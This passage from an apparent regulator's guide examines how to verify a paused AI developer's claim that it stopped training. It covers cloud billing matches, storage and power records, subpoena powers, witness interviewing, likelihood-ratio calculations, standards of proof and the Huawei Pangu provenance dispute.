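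Both companies declined to comment to the Financial Times, and The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* also had no confirmation from either. If the documents are genuine, the inference figures are probably the most solid part, since they are quarterly amounts that needed no calculation. Converting them into computing use requires a price per chip-hour. At $2, $5.02 billion would pay for about 580,000 chips running continuously for six months. At $1, it would pay for twice as many.

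The bigger limitation for a regulator is that Zitron had no figure for training. A source told TechCrunch that OpenAI paid for most of its training with credits from Microsoft and for most of its inference in cash, according to Storyboard18's *Leaked papers reveal scale of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft*. Someone watching OpenAI's bank account would therefore have missed most of the training, which a pause forbids, and seen mainly inference, which it permits. OpenAI also used at least four cloud companies besides Microsoft.

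Official disclosures are more trustworthy but too coarse to show whether training continued. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. That category combines pretraining with employees' everyday use of Claude, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between them. The invented $31 million would be about 0.35% of the half-year total, too small to notice.

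### Storage, network and ordinary servers

Storage charges may show more clearly than chip charges whether the developer was training a model or answering requests. Suppose each checkpoint of the disputed model takes 10 terabytes, the job saves one every two hours, and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month. Over 40 days the job would save 480 checkpoints, or 4,800 terabytes, which would cost about $96,000 a month to keep. That is tiny compared with the cost of the chips, but servers answering requests would not need to store nearly that much data. The developer could delete the checkpoints afterwards, but the provider's old bills would still show how much it had stored.

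Reinforcement learning saves checkpoints too, so storage charges can't settle the most important question in the invented case. Charges for ordinary servers might help, because reinforcement learning on coding or computer tasks needs practice environments, which often run on servers without AI chips. The bill lists these as a different machine type. If the hall was busy for 40 days and the developer's use of ordinary servers didn't rise, that kind of reinforcement learning becomes less likely. This is weak evidence, though, because the environments could run on spare processors inside the AI servers or at another supplier. Reinforcement learning on maths problems needs hardly any extra machines.

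Network charges are harder to use. Pretraining produces heavy traffic between chips in a cluster, but providers usually don't charge for it. They usually do charge for data that leaves their network, such as answers to customers, but text answers are small. AWS also leaves the resource ID field blank on data-transfer lines, so the bill may not link any traffic to the hall.

Before drawing conclusions from these lines, the regulator should compare them with the developer's bills from before the pause, when it had no reason to disguise its jobs. If declared pretraining and reinforcement learning looked similar on those bills, the lines can't distinguish between the two.

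### Matching the contract, the invoice and the log

Accountants often compare the order, the delivery record and the invoice before paying a supplier, a check called a three-way match. The regulator can do the same with the rental contract, the invoice and the provider's own usage log. The contract shows what the developer was entitled to use, the invoice shows what it owed, and the log shows which servers ran for which account. The table lists four possible results for the 40 days in the invented case.

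| Contract | Invoice | Provider's usage log | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 chips, reserved for a year | $31 million | 15.7 million chip-hours | The servers were running, but the kind of work is still open |
| 16,384 chips, reserved for a year | $31 million | 0.6 million chip-hours | The developer paid for mostly idle chips, and the alleged run didn't happen in this hall |
| 16,384 chips, reserved for a year | Nothing | 15.7 million chip-hours | Credits, an earlier payment or another payer may have covered the work |
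| None in the developer's name | Nothing to the developer | 15.7 million chip-hours for another customer | The regulator has to find out who that customer is and who used its account |

The second result is reliable only if the log is, so the regulator should check that the log covers every server in the hall and compare it with the power readings. The first result needs a similar check, because a provider may count a server as running when its chips are idle.

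The regulator should get these records directly from the cloud provider, because a developer can edit a spreadsheet before handing it over. The developer can also export a less detailed version without editing anything, since AWS lets customers choose whether their reports identify individual servers. Financial auditors often confirm balances directly with the bank for the same reason. Once secrecy no longer matters, the regulator can also ask the developer for its copy. Any unexplained difference between the two copies would itself be evidence.

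### What a regulator can demand

To collect these records quietly, a regulator needs the power to order a third party to produce them and to forbid it from telling its customer. The regulator also needs a way to get records held abroad, since the data center may be in another country.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what a cloud company may disclose to the government about a customer. With a subpoena, officials can obtain the customer's name and address, the types of service used, the times of its sessions and how it paid. More detailed records generally require a warrant or a court order, and to get the order officials must present facts showing that the records matter to an ongoing criminal investigation. A regulator checking a voluntary pause might therefore learn who paid for the hall without seeing the hourly log. A provider could also dispute whether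 the Act covers a private lease of an entire hall, because it applies to services offered to the public.

The Act also requires a provider to preserve records for 90 days if a government body asks, and for another 90 if it asks again. It lets the provider disclose records if the customer agrees, so a developer could give standing consent on the day it announces a pause. The regulator could later go to the provider without alerting anyone. An auditor hired by the developer has no subpoena power, so it would depend on this kind of consent.

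The SEC has stronger powers over companies that sell shares to the public. It can subpoena a developer's bank or equipment lessors, and in *SEC v. Jerry T. O'Brien* (1984) the Supreme Court held that it needn't notify the target of these subpoenas. The limits on cloud records still apply to the SEC. The European Commission's power to demand documents under the AI Act is aimed at model makers, so the Commission would probably have to ask the developer for its cloud records.

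Cloud providers need customers' names, payment details and usage to bill them. US sanctions give providers a reason to check who their customers are, but not to record what those customers train. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large models. The proposal wouldn't have covered an American developer renting from an American provider.

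### Providers with something to gain

A cloud provider may not be neutral. If it has invested in the developer, it might warn the developer about a records request or be slow to answer it. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and along with Microsoft they sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Mint reports that Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in financing and that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. But Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, a Russian report citing TechCrunch, puts the stake at 14.7% after the listing, which would be worth about $206 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it mentions.

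A cloud provider that competes with its customer could gain from a finding against that customer, or from leaking that a regulator had asked about it. SpaceX, for example, was training its own model, Grok 5, in one of the two data centres where it rents capacity to Anthropic. But SpaceX also has a reason to protect Anthropic, since either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice and SpaceX would then lose more than a billion dollars a month.

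The regulator should therefore ask for the provider's raw logs instead of a summary, and keep the allegation out of the request. It can also name the few employees allowed to handle the request and forbid them to discuss it with the investment or sales teams. The power supplier's readings are a useful check on both kinds of bias.

The provider's interests affect how much its logs prove. If a provider that invested in the developer produces logs showing that the hall was busy for all 40 days, the regulator can give them more weight than the same logs from a rival, because the investor had a reason to make the hall look idle. A rival's logs deserve extra weight if they show an idle hall, because the rival had a reason to make it look busy.

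## Finding and questioning more witnesses

In the invented case, the colleague's word is the only evidence that the job was pretraining and that the head of research ordered it. The regulator has not yet approached the colleague. Other people who worked on or near the job might also know what it was and who ordered it.

### Who else would know

Many people work on a large model. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Companies define "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out data-centre and supplier staff. A single 40-day run would need far fewer people, but it would still need some staff to attend to it.

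According to Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, pretraining the largest model on about 16,000 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. At that rate, the engineer's job would have stopped about 310 times. Software handled all but three of Meta's interruptions without much manual work, so the developer's engineers may not have noticed most of theirs. Technicians would still have had to deal with the broken parts.

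| Witness | What they could confirm from their own knowledge | What they probably couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators of the scheduler | Chip count, dates, and the account that submitted the job | Kind of work, unless they had opened the launch settings |
| On-call engineers | Dates, and often the kind of work, because error messages can show what a program was doing | Who ordered the job |
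| Data-centre technicians | Site, and whether the hall was busy on the days they worked there | What the chips were computing |
| Cloud account staff | Site, number of chips rented, and any request for more during the pause | Whether the customer was training a model |
| Contractors | A particular piece of the work, such as preparing new training data | Site, chip count and most dates |
| Recent leavers | Anything up to their last day, including plans for the run | Whether the run continued after they left |

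The technicians and account staff work for the cloud provider, so the developer can't fire them, although the provider may have its own reasons to protect a customer. Former employees of the developer also have less to fear, but some still own shares in the company and others left angry. Someone who resigned on the tenth day of the pause can't confirm that a training run lasted 40 days.

### When a second witness adds something

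The engineer's report, with its likelihood ratio of 4, raised the odds to 4 to 19, or 17%. Suppose a second witness's report also has a ratio of 4, and that witness learned nothing from the engineer or the colleague. Multiplying the two ratios gives 16, so the odds become 16 to 19, or 46%. A third witness of the same kind would raise the probability to 77%.

If the second witness also heard the story from the colleague, the second report adds little evidence. Someone who tells one person a story will often tell another, whether or not it's true. Suppose the colleague would have told the second witness 90% of the time if the story was right and 85% of the time if it was mistaken. The second report then has a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06. The two reports together have a ratio of 4.2, which raises the probability only to 18%. Curveball's nearly 100 reports had the same weakness, because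 they all came from one person.

Two people can also make the same mistake without having spoken to each other. If an administrator and an on-call engineer both believe the job was pretraining because its name included "pretrain", they are relying on the same label. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would count that label twice.

A witness may also be independent on some claims but not others. A technician who found the hall hot and noisy on every shift for six weeks is a new source on the site and dates, but not on the kind of work. If the colleague agrees to talk, the regulator shouldn't multiply in another ratio, because the engineer's ratio of 4 already includes some credit for what the colleague said. It should work out a new ratio for the two of them together.

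These questions help to uncover a shared source:

- What was the first thing you saw or heard about this job, and when?
- Who first called it pretraining, you or somebody else?
- How did that person know?
- Whom have you discussed it with since, and what have you read about it?
- What would you have thought the job was if you had never had those conversations?

The interviewer should ask one person after another the third question until it leads to somebody who saw the evidence. Shared mistakes can also reveal a common source. If the job ran for 40 days and two witnesses both say 38, one of them probably got the number from the other, or both got it from a third person. A shared correct answer is weaker evidence of a common source, since each witness could have seen the true number independently.

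### How to interview

Leading questions can change what people remember. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going. Students who heard that the cars "smashed into" each other estimated about 41 miles an hour on average, compared with 32 for those who heard "contacted". In a second experiment, they asked students a week after the film whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 students who had heard "smashed" remembered some, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit". So the interviewer should ask what the hall was used for in August, and wait for the witness to bring up training.

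Witnesses should give their accounts separately, before they can compare them. In a 2003 study, Fiona Gabbert and colleagues showed pairs of people films of the same event from different angles, so that each person saw details the other couldn't. After the pairs talked, 71% of them reported at least one detail that only their partner could have seen. A regulator can't interview thirty employees at once, but it can interview those closest to the alleged training in one day and ask each of them whom they have talked to.

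Witnesses should be interviewed without a manager or company lawyer present. A company lawyer represents the company, and under US law the company usually decides whether to disclose what an employee tells that lawyer. In March 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, told the Security Council that they had asked 38 people for private interviews and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. He thought undue influence was hard to rule out inside the country, and that interviewing people abroad might solve this. For a company's employees, the equivalent would be a neutral office away from the developer's cameras and door logs.

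The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes similar interviews for AI researchers and suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. An employee also needs protection from the regulator, which their own lawyer can provide. The developer can reasonably worry about trade secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions, and a regulator could show the developer the list of topics in advance without revealing the allegation.

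The interviewer should hold back some details the regulator already knows, such as the job's name, its start time and the account that submitted it. A witness who volunteers the right name shows knowledge that merely agreeing to the interviewer's suggestion would not. Holding back evidence also helps to expose lies. In a 2006 experiment by Maria Hartwig and colleagues, police trainees questioned students, half of whom had taken a wallet. Trainees taught to withhold the evidence until the suspect had given a full account judged 85% of cases correctly, against 56% for the others. The students had much less at stake than engineers whose jobs depend on the company, so the benefit in a real case could be smaller.

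Lie detectors are a poor substitute for more witnesses. Scher notes that the CIA and NSA require polygraph tests of all their staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, but if a regulator followed up every failed test, nearly everyone it investigated would be honest.

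#### Protecting the first source

Interviewing only the four people who opened the job list on both nights would expose the engineer, just as a narrow preservation order would. Choosing people by role is safer, for example everyone who was on call, administered the scheduler or led a training team during the pause. If that comes to 60 people at 90 minutes each, the interviews take 90 hours, which is a small burden compared with the harm of exposing the engineer.

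The engineer and the colleague should be on the list too, because leaving out an obvious witness could draw attention to them. The interviewer shouldn't know which of the 60 made the report, and should ask everyone the same questions. The interview is also the first safe opportunity to hear the colleague's account. If the engineer tells the same story again, the regulator learns that the account is consistent but still has only one witness to it.

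Interviews on this scale alert the developer to the investigation, so they belong after the quiet requests to suppliers. Investigators can interview former employees and the provider's technicians earlier.

### When several accusations tell a judge little

Several accusations can be weak evidence even when the accusers have never spoken to each other. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a manager who has two chances to commit an offence, with a different witness to each. A judge who has only the witnesses' reports convicts if guilt is probable enough. If a witness accuses the manager and the judge acquits, the witness suffers a loss, *c*, through retaliation or stigma. Each witness also has a private feeling about the manager, ω, which is low for someone with a grudge.

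In the version with one possible offence and one witness, a witness who saw the offence accuses the manager if

ω ≤ *b* − *c* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

and a witness who saw nothing does so if

ω ≤ −*c* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

Here *q* is the chance that an accusation leads to conviction, and *b* is how much the witness wants to see a guilty manager punished. The two cutoffs are always *b* apart. If feelings follow a standard bell curve, *b* is 1, *c* is 10 and *q* is 80%, the cutoffs are −1.5 for witnesses who saw an offence and −2.5 for those who saw nothing. About 6.7% of the first group and 0.6% of the second accuse the manager, so an accusation has a likelihood ratio of about 11.

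With the second offence and second witness added, the judge convicts if the manager probably committed at least one offence. When the punishment is severe, the judge convicts only if both witnesses accuse, so the manager can commit one offence fairly safely but not two. A witness who saw an offence knows this, expects the other witness to have seen nothing, and fears being the only accuser. A witness who saw nothing has more reason to expect the other to speak, which makes a false accusation less risky. The two witnesses' cutoffs for accusing therefore move closer together. If they were −1.5 and −1.6, then 6.7% of those who saw an offence would accuse, against 5.5% of those who didn't. Since only one of the two witnesses can have seen an offence, two accusations would be only 1.2 times as likely if an offence had occurred as if none had. As the punishment grows, this ratio approaches 1, and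 offences become common.

The result depends on four conditions:

- The accused could have committed several offences, each seen by a different witness.
- The judge asks whether the accused committed at least one of them, without having to say which.
- The punishment is large compared with the gain from an offence.
- Accusing someone costs more if the judge clears them than if the judge convicts them.

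Accusations remain informative if the judge decides each charge separately, or if there is only one witness. A more moderate punishment can also help, because the manager then tends to commit both offences or neither, so a witness who saw one can expect support. But the punishment would need careful tuning, and guilty managers would commit more offences.

Protecting accusers completely makes an accusation weaker evidence in this model. With one witness and *c* at zero, the cutoffs in the example become 1 and 0, so 84% of those who saw an offence would accuse the manager, and so would 50% of those who saw nothing. The ratio drops to 1.7 because nothing deters people with a grudge. Keeping accusations secret unless both witnesses make one would remove the fear of standing alone, but it would also let people make false accusations without risk.

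The later version of the paper, Pei and Strulovici's *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2021), identifies the rule that leads to the fewest offences for a given share of wrongful convictions. If few people would accuse falsely and society tolerates more mistakes, the chance of conviction should rise in proportion to the number of accusers. Otherwise, the judge should convict only when both people accuse. With the same bell curve of feelings, the first rule works better when society tolerates more than about 23% of convictions being wrong. A regulator that wants fewer errors than that would do better to require both people to accuse, even though testimony is weaker under that rule.

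The engineer's case doesn't meet the first condition, because any further witnesses would be describing the same run. The result would matter if one person at each of three sites reported a different small run and the regulator concluded that at least one report must be true. If two independent reports are each 80% likely to be true, there is a 96% chance that at least one is. But once accusers and developers know that the regulator combines reports this way, the 80% figures may no longer hold. Judging each run separately also has a drawback, because a developer that is almost certainly guilty of at least one of two runs could avoid a finding on either.

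### When colleagues speak against the reporter

Some colleagues may tell the regulator that the engineer is careless or difficult. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models this problem in Britain's National Health Service. In the model, a whistleblower reports a problem to the managers of a hospital trust, and each colleague can support the report, stay silent or build a written case against the whistleblower. The managers see how many colleagues support the report and what the complaints say, then decide whether to accept it.

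A colleague who supports the report has to give evidence, which invites questions about the colleague's own conduct. If the whole team took part in what went wrong, even people who believe the whistleblower have a reason to keep quiet. In the model, a colleague speaks up only if the problem is more serious than

(*k* + φ*H* + Δ × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)) ÷ *B*

where *k* is the trouble of testifying, φ*H* is the harm from exposing oneself, Δ is what a colleague gains by having stayed silent if managers reject the report, *s* is the share of colleagues whose support managers require, and *B* is the credit for supporting a report that managers accept. With invented values of 1 for *k* and *B*, 2 for φ*H* and Δ, and one half for *s*, the problem has to reach a seriousness of 5 before anyone speaks. Promising witnesses that their own part won't be used against them removes φ*H* and lowers the bar to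 3. Protecting the whistleblower from dismissal doesn't change it at all.

Written complaints do more damage than silence because they look like evidence that the engineer is unreliable. Suppose a regulator thinks colleagues would complain about the engineer in 60% of cases where the allegation is false and 10% where it is true. Complaints would then cut the probability that the allegation is true from 17% to 3%. But if it is true, colleagues who worked on the run have their own reasons to discredit the engineer. If they would complain in 50% of cases where the allegation is true, the probability should fall only to 15%. Ercole adds that the complaints stay in the file, where a later official can't tell which are strategic, even knowing that some may be.

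Ercole cites an employment tribunal's finding that the chairman and three directors of the Countess of Chester Hospital's trust had conspired to remove a chief executive who had made protected disclosures about the board. They deleted messages and offered her a settlement if she withdrew the disclosures. Most groups of colleagues who criticise a whistleblower are not conspiring, and some whistleblowers really are unreliable. Ercole's model has no estimated values, so it can't show how common either situation is. It also describes hospitals, where the managers judging a report may be responsible for the problem, whereas an outside regulator has less to hide.

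The regulator can still check when each complaint was written and whether its author worked on the disputed job. Complaints from before the pause are much harder to explain as retaliation than a cluster written in the week after the interviews began. The regulator can also follow Ercole's advice to establish whether the problem concerns one person or a whole team, and tell witnesses which it is before asking them to testify. In the invented case, it could say that it wants to know what one job did and won't penalise anyone who only kept the chips running. That promise shouldn't cover whoever ordered the run, and the regulator should remember that it gives junior staff a reason to blame somebody senior.

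### What silence is worth

If nobody else comes forward, the developer may argue that a secret run would have leaked. This argument is strong only if many people knew and each had a reasonable chance of speaking. The table starts from the 17% probability that the allegation is true, given the engineer's report, and shows what that probability becomes if the others stay silent. It assumes that people decide independently and that nobody makes a false report.

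| Others who knew | Each has a 1% chance of speaking | Each has a 5% chance of speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 14% |
| 50 | 11% | 2% |
| 300 | 1% | Close to 0% |

If only five people would have known about the training, their silence is almost no evidence that it didn't happen. Silence from 300 isn't decisive either, because people at one company don't decide independently whether to speak. They have similar confidentiality agreements, and they have seen what happened to the last person who complained. If there is a 50% chance that fear keeps everybody quiet, silence can't lower the probability that the developer kept training below about 10%, however many people knew.

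No survey gives the chance that someone who knows of wrongdoing will speak. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) comes closest, with a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Between 57% and 67% of those sampled suffered retaliation, and between 20% and 33% had taken part in the wrongdoing. At least two-thirds first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. The wrongdoing lasted a median of three years in the 19 cases where it was continuing and had a known end date. A few weeks of silence after a 40-day run is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. The sample includes only people who eventually spoke, so it can't show how many never did.

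Half of those whistleblowers first reported inside their own organisation, so a regulator that has heard nothing should ask the developer for every internal complaint about training since the pause began, including any that managers dismissed.

Baker and colleagues warn that a developer hiding a training run might confine the work to a small, well-vetted and closely watched group, and that AI systems able to do engineering work could shrink the group further. But Scher and colleagues point out that people working on a secret run may fear what it could produce, which would make them more likely to speak. Engineers might feel this fear more strongly if their developer had paused for safety reasons.

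A witness's answer to a direct question is stronger evidence than a witness's silence. Suppose three engineers who were on call for the hall each say, in separate interviews, that it ran only evaluations, and each can describe particular faults they fixed. The allegation could then be true only if all three were lying or mistaken. If they instead say they don't know what the jobs were, their answers add very little.

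### Relying on people the developer employs

One weakness of employees' testimony is that the developer chooses, pays and can dismiss them. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of interviews as unclear because it depends on how well people can lie. A company could rehearse five loyal engineers until their stories matched, and the regulator could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Scher suggests that five or more employees in different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden work is under way. These statements would be nearly worthless if the company picked people who couldn't have known about such work, so the regulator should choose who signs.

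Physical records can't show intent. A scheduler's log might record that the job started at 2 a.m. from the head of research's account, but not whether the head of research typed the command, an assistant used the account, or a script restarted a forgotten job. Internal messages could settle this, but they are on the developer's servers, and some instructions are never written down. A witness can tell the regulator who exchanged the relevant messages and on what date, and the regulator can then demand them without having to trust the witness.

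If investigators find no message about the order, the claim about who gave it may rest on testimony alone. The person who launched the job is the most likely to know who ordered it, but also has the most to gain by naming someone else. Testimony from a second person who was in the room, or whom the head of research asked for chips that week, would be stronger evidence than testimony from several people who heard about the order later.

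## Combining the evidence and reaching a finding

The regulator combines the power readings, chip-hour accounts and interviews by starting from the odds after the engineer's report, 4 to 19 (a 17% probability), and multiplying them by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. All the ratios below are assumptions made for this invented case.

### If the evidence points to a secret run

Suppose the hall's meter recorded a steady 20 MW for all 40 days. The developer can document only half of its 20-million-chip-hour reinforcement-learning job, which brings the unexplained total to 15.8 million chip-hours, just enough for the alleged run. Then an on-call engineer, who never discussed the job with the first engineer or the colleague, describes an error message from a program in that hall that was training a new model from random weights.

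| Evidence | Assumed ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's report | 4 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Steady 20 MW in the hall | 1.5 | 6 to 19 | 24% |
| 15.8 million unexplained chip-hours | 8 | 48 to 19 | 72% |
| Independent witness | 5 | 240 to 19 | 93% |

Each ratio is one guess divided by another. The ratio of 8 would be right if a gap this large appeared in 40% of cases where the allegation was true and 5% of cases where it was false. But an honest developer whose job ran inefficiently would show the same gap. If the gap appeared in 10% of cases where the allegation was false, the ratio would be 4.

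The unexplained chip-hours raise the probability that the claim is true more than any other evidence, so the regulator should examine them most closely. They may have gone to permitted work that nobody recorded. Hans Blix made a similar point about Iraq in February 2003, when he told the Security Council not to conclude that weapons existed just because they were unaccounted for, though he didn't rule out that they did.

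Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each one takes account of the evidence already counted. The regulator already knows the hall was busy when it looks at the chip-hours, so the ratio of 8 should compare how likely a gap is when reports about busy halls are true and when they are false. A gap is less surprising at a busy hall than at an idle one.

### When an assumption is wrong

The next table changes the assumptions and recalculates the 93%.

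| Change | Probability |
|---|---|
| Any one ratio is half as large | 86% |
| The ratios for the report, the gap and the witness are all half as large | 61% |
| The gap already reflects the power reading, so the 1.5 drops out | 89% |
| The witness heard the story from the colleague, so the 5 falls to about 1.06 | 73% |
| Both of the shared sources above | 64% |
| The base rate is 1% instead of 5% | 71% |
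| The base rate is 20% | 98% |

The ratios are multiplied together, so halving any one of them has the same effect on the result. A regulator that suspects one ratio is twice as high as it should be can correct the result without knowing which one it is.

The power reading and the chip-hour account would share a source if the developer had used the hall's meter to estimate how long its chips were idle. Counting both would then add only a few points. Losing the witness's independence weakens the case more than the fall to 73% suggests, because the gap can't show what the missing hours were used for. Without her, the claim that the job was pretraining would again depend on the colleague. Before relying on either figure, the regulator should ask her whether she saw the error message herself.

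### If the evidence points the other way

Suppose instead that the hall drew 2 MW throughout. With an assumed likelihood ratio of 0.02, the odds fall to 0.08 to 19, a probability of about 0.4%.

The ratio is above zero because the meter might have missed a generator, or the colleague might have named the wrong hall. A ratio of 0.02 is right only if such errors are rare. Suppose the colleague would name the wrong hall in one true report out of five, and a wrongly named hall would be as likely to be idle as the right one would be if the report were false. The ratio would then be 0.2, and the probability that the run happened somewhere would be 4%. The reading would still rule out a run in the hall the colleague named.

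#### What an empty search shows

Most searches don't produce a reading as clear as 2 MW. They simply fail to find anything. That counts against the allegation only to the extent that the search would have found the run if it had happened. If *d* is the chance that it would have, and the search never raises false alarms, then

odds after an empty search = odds before × (1 − *d*)

For example, the regulator might check 36 random chip-hours and find nothing wrong. If every check can expose a false entry, the sample had a 95% chance of catching the alleged run, and the probability that the run happened falls from 17% to 1%. If only half the checks work, it falls to 4%. If the developer could edit all the records used in the checks, it stays at 17%.

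For the same reason, missing records can't refute the insider's claim. If the developer routinely deleted its logs before it received the preservation order, *d* is zero for those logs. If it deleted them afterwards, the deletion is itself evidence, though it may have been accidental. In US federal civil cases, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

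#### False as told, true in another form

A regulator can disprove the engineer's account and still miss a breach. The developer might have run the job in a different hall, or for four days instead of forty. It might have stopped pretraining before the pause and restarted it on only 64 chips, which would also be a breach but hard to find in any of the records.

The regulator can't rule out every version of the allegation, so it can reasonably stop once it can explain what the engineer saw. In the 2 MW case, the job list showed 16,384 chips in use in a hall where most of the servers were off. Perhaps somebody had reserved the chips for a job that never started, and the log would show this. If nobody can explain the entry, the regulator has a reason to check the other halls.

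The engineer may also have described the job correctly but misread the terms of the pause, so the finding should quote the terms it applies.

### How much proof each action needs

A regulator needs little evidence to ask for records. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court said that an agency may investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or even to assure itself that nobody is violating it. At 17%, the engineer's report is enough to justify a request for records.

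Courts in the United States and England usually find that a company broke a civil rule if the violation is more likely than not, a standard known as the balance of probabilities. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. US courts also use a standard between the two, "clear and convincing evidence", for some civil cases with grave consequences, such as committing somebody to a psychiatric hospital. Neither of the two higher standards has an official percentage.

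The regulator can work out its own threshold from the harm that each kind of mistake would do:

lowest probability for a finding = harm of a wrong finding ÷ (harm of a wrong finding + harm of a wrong clearance)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%.

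| Action | Standard | Position in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Request to suppliers for records | Suspicion | The engineer's report is enough |
| Finding that the developer broke its pause | Balance of probabilities | Met at 93%, and still met if any one ratio is halved |
| Very large fine or a ban on training | About 91%, on Blackstone's ratio | Met at 93%, but not if any one ratio is halved |
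| Finding that the head of research ordered the run | Depends on the penalty | Needs separate evidence |

The law doesn't always require more proof for a heavier penalty. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), an investment manager whom the SEC had barred from the industry argued that such a severe sanction required clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court disagreed and accepted the balance of probabilities, which means anything over 50%. But the manager had been able to challenge the evidence at a hearing. A regulator that keeps its main source secret can't give the developer as full a chance to do so, which is a good reason to require a higher probability before imposing a severe penalty.

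A finding should require evidence about the developer's own chips, even if the probability that it cheated is already above the threshold. Suppose inspectors had found that 60 out of 100 paused developers cheated. The next developer would then be 60% likely to have cheated before anybody had looked at it, but punishing it for what the others did would be unfair. Requiring this evidence also guards against an overestimated base rate deciding the case unnoticed.

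The regulator should also judge each claim separately. Suppose the breach is 93% likely, and that if it happened there is a 60% chance that the head of research ordered it. The chance that the head of research ordered a breach is then about 56%. Naming that person in a public finding would be reckless, even though the claim is more likely true than not.

### Confirmed, refuted or undetermined

Courts normally have to choose between two answers. In an English case in 2008, Lord Hoffmann wrote that the law has no room for a finding that something might have happened. The burden of proof makes this workable, because the side that has to prove a fact loses if the evidence falls short. A regulator reporting on a pause doesn't have to decide between two sides, so it can use three outcomes:

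- The allegation is confirmed if its probability is above the standard for the action and stays there after the regulator halves any one ratio and merges any records that may share a source. Some evidence on the kind of work must also come from outside the original account.
- It is refuted if a reliable record is incompatible with it, or if a search that would very probably have found the run found nothing. The regulator must also have checked the likeliest other sites and dates.
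- Everything else is undetermined, including cases in which the records no longer exist.

At 93%, the invented allegation is confirmed for a civil finding. In the 2 MW ending, the allegation is refuted once the regulator has checked the provider's other halls. If the regulator had stopped at 72%, before finding the witness, the right finding would have been "undetermined".

A third outcome, such as "undetermined", can be unfair to the accused. Scottish criminal courts long had a verdict of "not proven", which had the same legal effect as "not guilty" but left some acquitted people under suspicion. The Scottish Parliament voted in 2025 to abolish it. A regulator can reduce this harm by explaining what evidence was missing and why. For example, if the finding states that the provider deleted the log under its normal 30-day policy, readers have less reason to guess that someone was at fault.

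*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool with a similar design, which traces an AI model's ancestry by comparing its weights with those of known models. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error the tool could make. It reports a match only when it calculates a probability of at least 90%, and it labels scores between 50% and 90% as unresolved. If it can't compute a measurement, it fills in the average for unrelated models, so the gap doesn't count as evidence that the models are related.

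In Bin Adil and Aamir's test on 15 real models, the tool made no false accusations in 107 difficult comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate of false accusations could still be close to 3%. They fitted the probabilities on artificial models, so a calculated probability of 90% may be inaccurate in practice. The same caution applies to a regulator's calculated 93%.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

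A dispute in China shows how an allegation can stay undetermined when nobody outside the company sees its training records. On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion weights. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model runs for each piece of text. Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. Its accusers said it had started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They were alleging that Huawei had done less pretraining than it claimed, the reverse of the engineer's allegation.

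#### The technical analysis

On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Zhang (2025), its unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, although the paper lists six names. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, calculated how widely the numbers were spread in each layer's attention matrices, the blocks of weights with which a model relates words to one another. This gave each model four curves running through its layers. They measured how closely the curves of two models matched, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

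Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.927 on average, and between 0.867 and 0.973 on the individual curves. Most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also found strong similarities between models known to be related, including a mixture-of-experts model that its makers had built from a smaller ordinary model. HonestAGI accused Huawei of doing the same.

The score of 0.927 is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models score that high. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. Pangu also splits text into tokens differently from Qwen, and Yoon and colleagues guessed that this was because Huawei had randomly reset part of the model. They gave the amount of training text as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. They also accused Huawei of possibly fabricating its technical report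 and wrote that the model's main contributors were probably aware of the misconduct, but nobody can determine what the contributors knew from the model's weights.

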